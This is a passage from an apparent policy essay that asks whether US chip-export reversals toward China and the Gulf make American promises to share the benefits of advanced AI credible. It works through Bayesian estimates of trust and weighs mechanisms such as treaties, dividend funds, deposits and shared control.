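The government's own offers are narrower. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Under it, groups of American companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for sale abroad, and federal agencies can help finance the ones the government selects. The program is for allies and partners, and one of its stated aims is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, so it excludes China.

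The Gulf agreements are also offers to sell. In May 2025 Trump announced an AI partnership with the United Arab Emirates, which promised to invest in American data centers in return. News reports said the country might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, mostly for data centers that American companies would run. That November the Commerce Department authorized G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each if they met security and reporting requirements. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, criticized the government for promoting American AI mainly to "a handful of wealthy dictatorships" while mostly overlooking the much larger group of poorer countries that need the technology.

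| Offer | Who makes it | Who would benefit | What they would get | Is China included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's deal for adversaries | A private researcher | China and other adversaries | Noninterference and peaceful benefits | Yes, once it has clearly lost the race |
| Aschenbrenner's broader offer | A private researcher | Many countries, including non-democracies | Peaceful benefits and a promise of no attack | Not named |
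| Amodei's coalition | The head of an AI company | Countries that support the coalition | The benefits of powerful AI | Not named, but adversaries could join if they stopped competing |
| American AI Exports Program | The US government | Allies and partners | A chance to buy American AI, with help to finance it | No |
| Gulf agreements | The US government | The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Permission to buy advanced chips | No |

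Whether a chip sale counts as benefit sharing depends on the definition. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines it broadly, as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to what AI produces. A rich country can share the resources for building AI, such as chips; access to finished models; or the money that AI earns. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* calls the ideas of "sharing" and "benefits" "rather nebulous and contested". Because the terms are so vague, Washington could promise China "the benefits of superintelligence", deliver a few medicines and some three-year-old models, and say that it had kept its promise.

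### The case that the chip deals are bad news

The US government stopped H20 sales to China with a letter to a single company, and China's access later depended on a price that one president set. A country that gave up its own AI program in return for a promise of benefits would be relying on something far more valuable, but American law would protect that promise no better unless Congress acted.

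Dennis and colleagues warned of a similar danger before the H20 ban. A country leading in AI could put new controls on a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to ease them in exchange for agreements that mainly preserve its own lead. Lutnick's account of the H20 as part of a trade for magnets fits this pattern. Dennis and colleagues also point out that a country that loses the benefits can end up worse off than if it had never received them, because it may have built its economy or public services around them.

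The promise would also have to survive a change of government. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence by 2030, and Trump's term ends in January 2029, so on that timetable a different president would have to keep the promise. A government's intentions can change because new people take over or because the same people want different things once they have more power, which *Demonstrating Restraint* calls the "type shift" problem. No official has ever held the kind of power that superintelligence might bring, so other countries could learn little from even an excellent record about how an official would use it.

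### The case that they are good news

In April 2025 the United States banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but by December it was offering China the much stronger H200. A Chinese official who had thought Washington meant to shut China out of advanced AI for good would have had to reconsider. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both want to keep rivals behind at first and bring them in later, and the chip deals at least show that an American president is willing to lift restrictions the government has imposed.

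American companies also have a lasting interest in selling. Huang argued for the China sales for years, and a company that makes money from foreign customers will keep arguing for such sales after the official who made a promise has left office. Markets may make formal promises partly unnecessary. Dennis and colleagues report that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded freely available models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using the leading models has been falling.

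But the commercial argument is much stronger for chips than for AI models. Nvidia sees Chinese AI developers as customers, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic see them as competitors. In January 2025, none of the three offered its chatbot in China, according to Dennis and colleagues. Even Nvidia's interest had limits, since it gave up its licensed sales to China in November 2026.

### How far the comparison carries

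Washington cannot easily take back a chip it has let a company deliver, but foreign users can lose access overnight to a model that runs on an American company's computers, as Anthropic's did in June 2026. If other countries benefit from AI mainly through access to models, the chip deals make American promises look more reliable than they are. Other benefits would be harder to withdraw. Once scientists abroad know the formula for a drug, they can keep making it, and a government can spend money it has already received, although it cannot count on the next payment.

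Nvidia earned money on every chip it sold to China, and the US government took a share. Giving benefits away is harder to sustain, because taxpayers or shareholders pay for it and the people who gain cannot vote in American elections. Foreign aid is probably a better guide than chip sales to whether rich countries will keep promises to share the benefits of AI. The United Nations asks them to give 0.7 percent of their national income in aid, and Dennis and colleagues report that in 2023 only five of 31 donor countries gave more than that.

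The countries that most need donated access to AI are the least able to buy it. Dennis and colleagues calculate that moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month at early 2025 prices, or about 9 percent of monthly income per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. Prices have since fallen a lot, but about a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection, and cheaper models don't help them. In 2024 a US-led partnership pledged $100 million to widen access to AI in developing countries, which is about what Nvidia's data center business now takes in every two hours.

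Washington restricted the chips because they could strengthen the Chinese military, and it would have much less reason to withhold a malaria vaccine. It already gives China data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions, since the debris would endanger American satellites too. So the H20 ban is weak evidence that the United States would hold back medicines. The ban is stronger evidence that it would hold back the most capable general-purpose models, because these can help design both vaccines and weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes a hypothetical future in which China gets models from the previous generation. The H200 offer was similar, since Washington kept back Nvidia's better chips.

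China could also have much less bargaining power by the time the United States had to keep a promise to share. In 2025 China could bargain with its rare earths. Aschenbrenner's deal would come when China and other adversaries "know they won't win". By then a superintelligent AI might have found substitutes for rare earths, and China might have no other way to punish the United States for breaking its word. Cebul and colleagues found in their experiment that power makes a country's assurances less believable.

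A dominant United States might also find it easier to be generous. If AI made its economy several times larger, a payment that now seems enormous would be a small part of the budget, and a defeated rival would be less frightening. Dennis and colleagues suggest that Washington might then share some benefits with competitors to reassure them and keep the peace. This is plausible, but sharing would depend on what the United States wants at the time. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that the same growth would also make any financial penalty for breaking the promise smaller relative to the economy.

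Aschenbrenner wants to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western AI projects. The offer could prevent those only if China believed it before the United States had won. The timing would matter less if the offer only had to persuade a country that had already lost, because that country would have few alternatives.

### How much should belief change?

Suppose an official in another country is 50 percent sure that the United States would keep a promise to share the benefits of AI. The official thinks that a reliable government would have made reversals like those over the H20 with a probability of 0.6, and an unreliable one with a probability of 0.9. After seeing the reversals, the official's confidence should be:

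(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 percent

If the official thinks that reliable governments change their export rules often, the first probability might be 0.8:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 47 percent

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters, so 0.2 and 0.3 would give the same answer as 0.6 and 0.9. The official therefore has to judge how many times more likely an unreliable government would be than a reliable one to behave this way, which is harder than deciding whether the reversals looked bad.

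The answer also depends on which events the official treats as evidence. Suppose the official's main worry is that Washington will never share anything with China. A government that would never share might have had only a 30 percent chance of offering the H200, while one willing to share later might have had a 60 percent chance. The offer would then raise the official's confidence that Washington is willing to share from 50 to 67 percent.

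| What the official sees | Probability if the promise is good | Probability if it is not | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals that are unusual for a reliable government | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40 percent |
| Reversals that are common even for a reliable government | 0.8 | 0.9 | 47 percent |
| An offer that a government bent on exclusion would rarely make | 0.6 | 0.3 | 67 percent |

The same president used the same flexible law for the H20 ban, its reversal and the H200 deal, so the second and third add much less evidence of unreliability than the first. An official who treated all three as independent signs, each with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, would count some of the same evidence more than once and end up at 23 percent.

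For China, the smaller fall seems more accurate, because the H20 ban broke no clear promise and Washington did not withdraw its permission for the H200. The letter to Anthropic should matter more to an ally than either chip deal. It concerned access to AI models, which is much closer to what a promise to share the benefits of AI would cover, and it applied to friendly countries that had done nothing to provoke it.

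A small change in confidence matters only if it changes what a country does. Suppose a full share of the benefits is worth 10 to a country, a broken promise is worth nothing, and building its own AI is worth 4.5 on average. The country does better by relying on the promise if it is more than 45 percent sure that Washington will keep it. A fall in confidence from 50 to 47 percent would not change its choice, but a fall to 40 percent would lead it to build its own AI instead.

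The same reasoning explains why *Demonstrating Restraint* is not entirely pessimistic about promises from a dominant power. Other governments may doubt that AI can produce such dominance, that the United States will achieve it first, or that the United States would use it to destroy them. If so, a modest reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking. They may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise only has to hold until they do.

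### Making the promise firmer

A penalty that applies only if a government breaks its promise makes the promise more credible than a large sacrifice to show good faith, which is not enough by itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that a government that secretly plans to break its promise gains even more than an honest one from keeping its rivals calm, so it would willingly make the sacrifice too.

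Delivering a benefit in advance is the surest way to convince a country that it will get it. Chinese companies kept every H20 they received before the April 2025 ban, and the ban would have hurt them much less if they had been able to stock up for two years. The H200 case is less encouraging, because hundreds of thousands of chips reached Hong Kong but the Chinese government would not let them into the mainland.

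A government cannot deliver a cure that AI has not found yet, but it could hand over copies of AI models as developers finish them. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, points out that one country can use a model without leaving less for others, and that copying a model costs nothing. A country with its own copy and enough chips to run it could not lose access overnight.

But the copy would soon fall behind. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend models with downloadable weights as a hedge against losing access to American ones, and they cite a British and American test of one of the best, China's Kimi K3. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Sharing the best models would close the gap, but nobody could recall them if they turned out to be dangerous. Dennis and colleagues add that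 sharing technology may tempt a country to join the race when it had been too far behind to try.

If a law had guaranteed the export of chips below a fixed level of performance, the Commerce Department could not have stopped H20 sales with a letter, and Nvidia would have avoided a $4.5 billion charge. A similar law for the H200 would have protected its licenses from sudden withdrawal, although it would not have made Beijing allow the chips in. Congress would have to pass such a law, however, and none of the chip bills before it in December 2026 guaranteed any sales to China.

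A new law can also end a promise. Aschenbrenner's model for cooperation among close allies is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill secretly pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. They later agreed to continue the cooperation after the war. But in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended it, and most members didn't know the agreements existed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the United States denied Britain and Canada the bomb, although both had taken part in the project. Britain then built its own. If the United States could do this to its closest wartime allies, China has little reason to trust a similar understanding between two leaders.

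Even if a president could withdraw from a treaty, it would probably require notice first. If H20 sales had continued at about $7 billion a quarter, their pace when the US banned them, six months' notice would have let Chinese companies buy about $14 billion more. A treaty could also have committed Beijing to let H200s in, which no American law could do. But two thirds of the Senate would have had to approve it, and few senators would have voted to guarantee China's supply of AI chips.

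Under a treaty on sharing, a country that expected payments or medicines would notice if they stopped, but the United States would have the harder task of verifying that the country was not secretly building superintelligence. The other country might also want proof that the United States was not hiding its best models. Scher and Thiergart think that verifying many kinds of AI agreement is feasible, but most of the methods they describe still need years of research.

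Dennis and colleagues discuss a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to other countries. Payments would grow with the companies' profits, and no president would have to propose them each year. Such a fund would not have given China any H20 or H200 chips, but its payments would have risen as Nvidia grew, even while Washington was blocking the chip sales. The United States could still freeze the fund's assets if they were held there, as it and its allies did with about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022.

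Shared control would go further. An allied AI project could give each member country one vote, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* considers decisions by simple majority. The members could then outvote the United States if it tried to keep the benefits for itself. Washington would be reluctant to join for that reason, and the proposal lists joint decisions and benefit sharing among the drawbacks for the US government. If a similar body had controlled export licenses in 2025, other members might have blocked the H20 ban or the H200 deal.

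**Dependence in both directions.** Of the five, only mutual dependence clearly operated in the chip deals. China's rare earths gave Washington a reason to lift the H20 ban, and the threat of renewed trouble may have helped to keep the H200 licenses in place. Mutual dependence worked without a treaty or trust. But China is trying to end its dependence by building its own chips, and the United States by finding other sources of rare earths. Many poorer countries have nothing comparable to withhold. They may do better by playing the United States and China off against each other, since China's Global AI Governance Initiative also promises "shared benefits".

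*Demonstrating Restraint* also considers a deposit that a government would lose if it broke its promise. If the government would gain 10 by breaking the promise and lose 2 in reputation, the deposit would have to be worth more than 8. A deposit of a few billion dollars could have compensated the H20's buyers and made the April ban more expensive. But a country on the verge of dominating the world might gain more by breaking its promise than it could ever deposit, and it might be strong enough to take the money back from whoever held it.

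Countries would not need to trust a winner's promise to share the benefits of AI if no single country won the race to superintelligence. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), an essay published in July 2026 calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would develop superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. China would keep its own AI industry, so it would lose less if the United States broke its promise. Aschenbrenner thinks agreements like this are unstable, because a government that cheated could gain a decisive lead within months.

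Selling more chips abroad would make such a slowdown harder to verify. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could start by visiting data centers and counting the chips, but they would need permission from every government with a large number of chips. Export controls keep the number of such governments small. Each large sale to a new partner, such as those to the Gulf, shares some of the benefits of AI now but adds another government that would have to consent to a later agreement.
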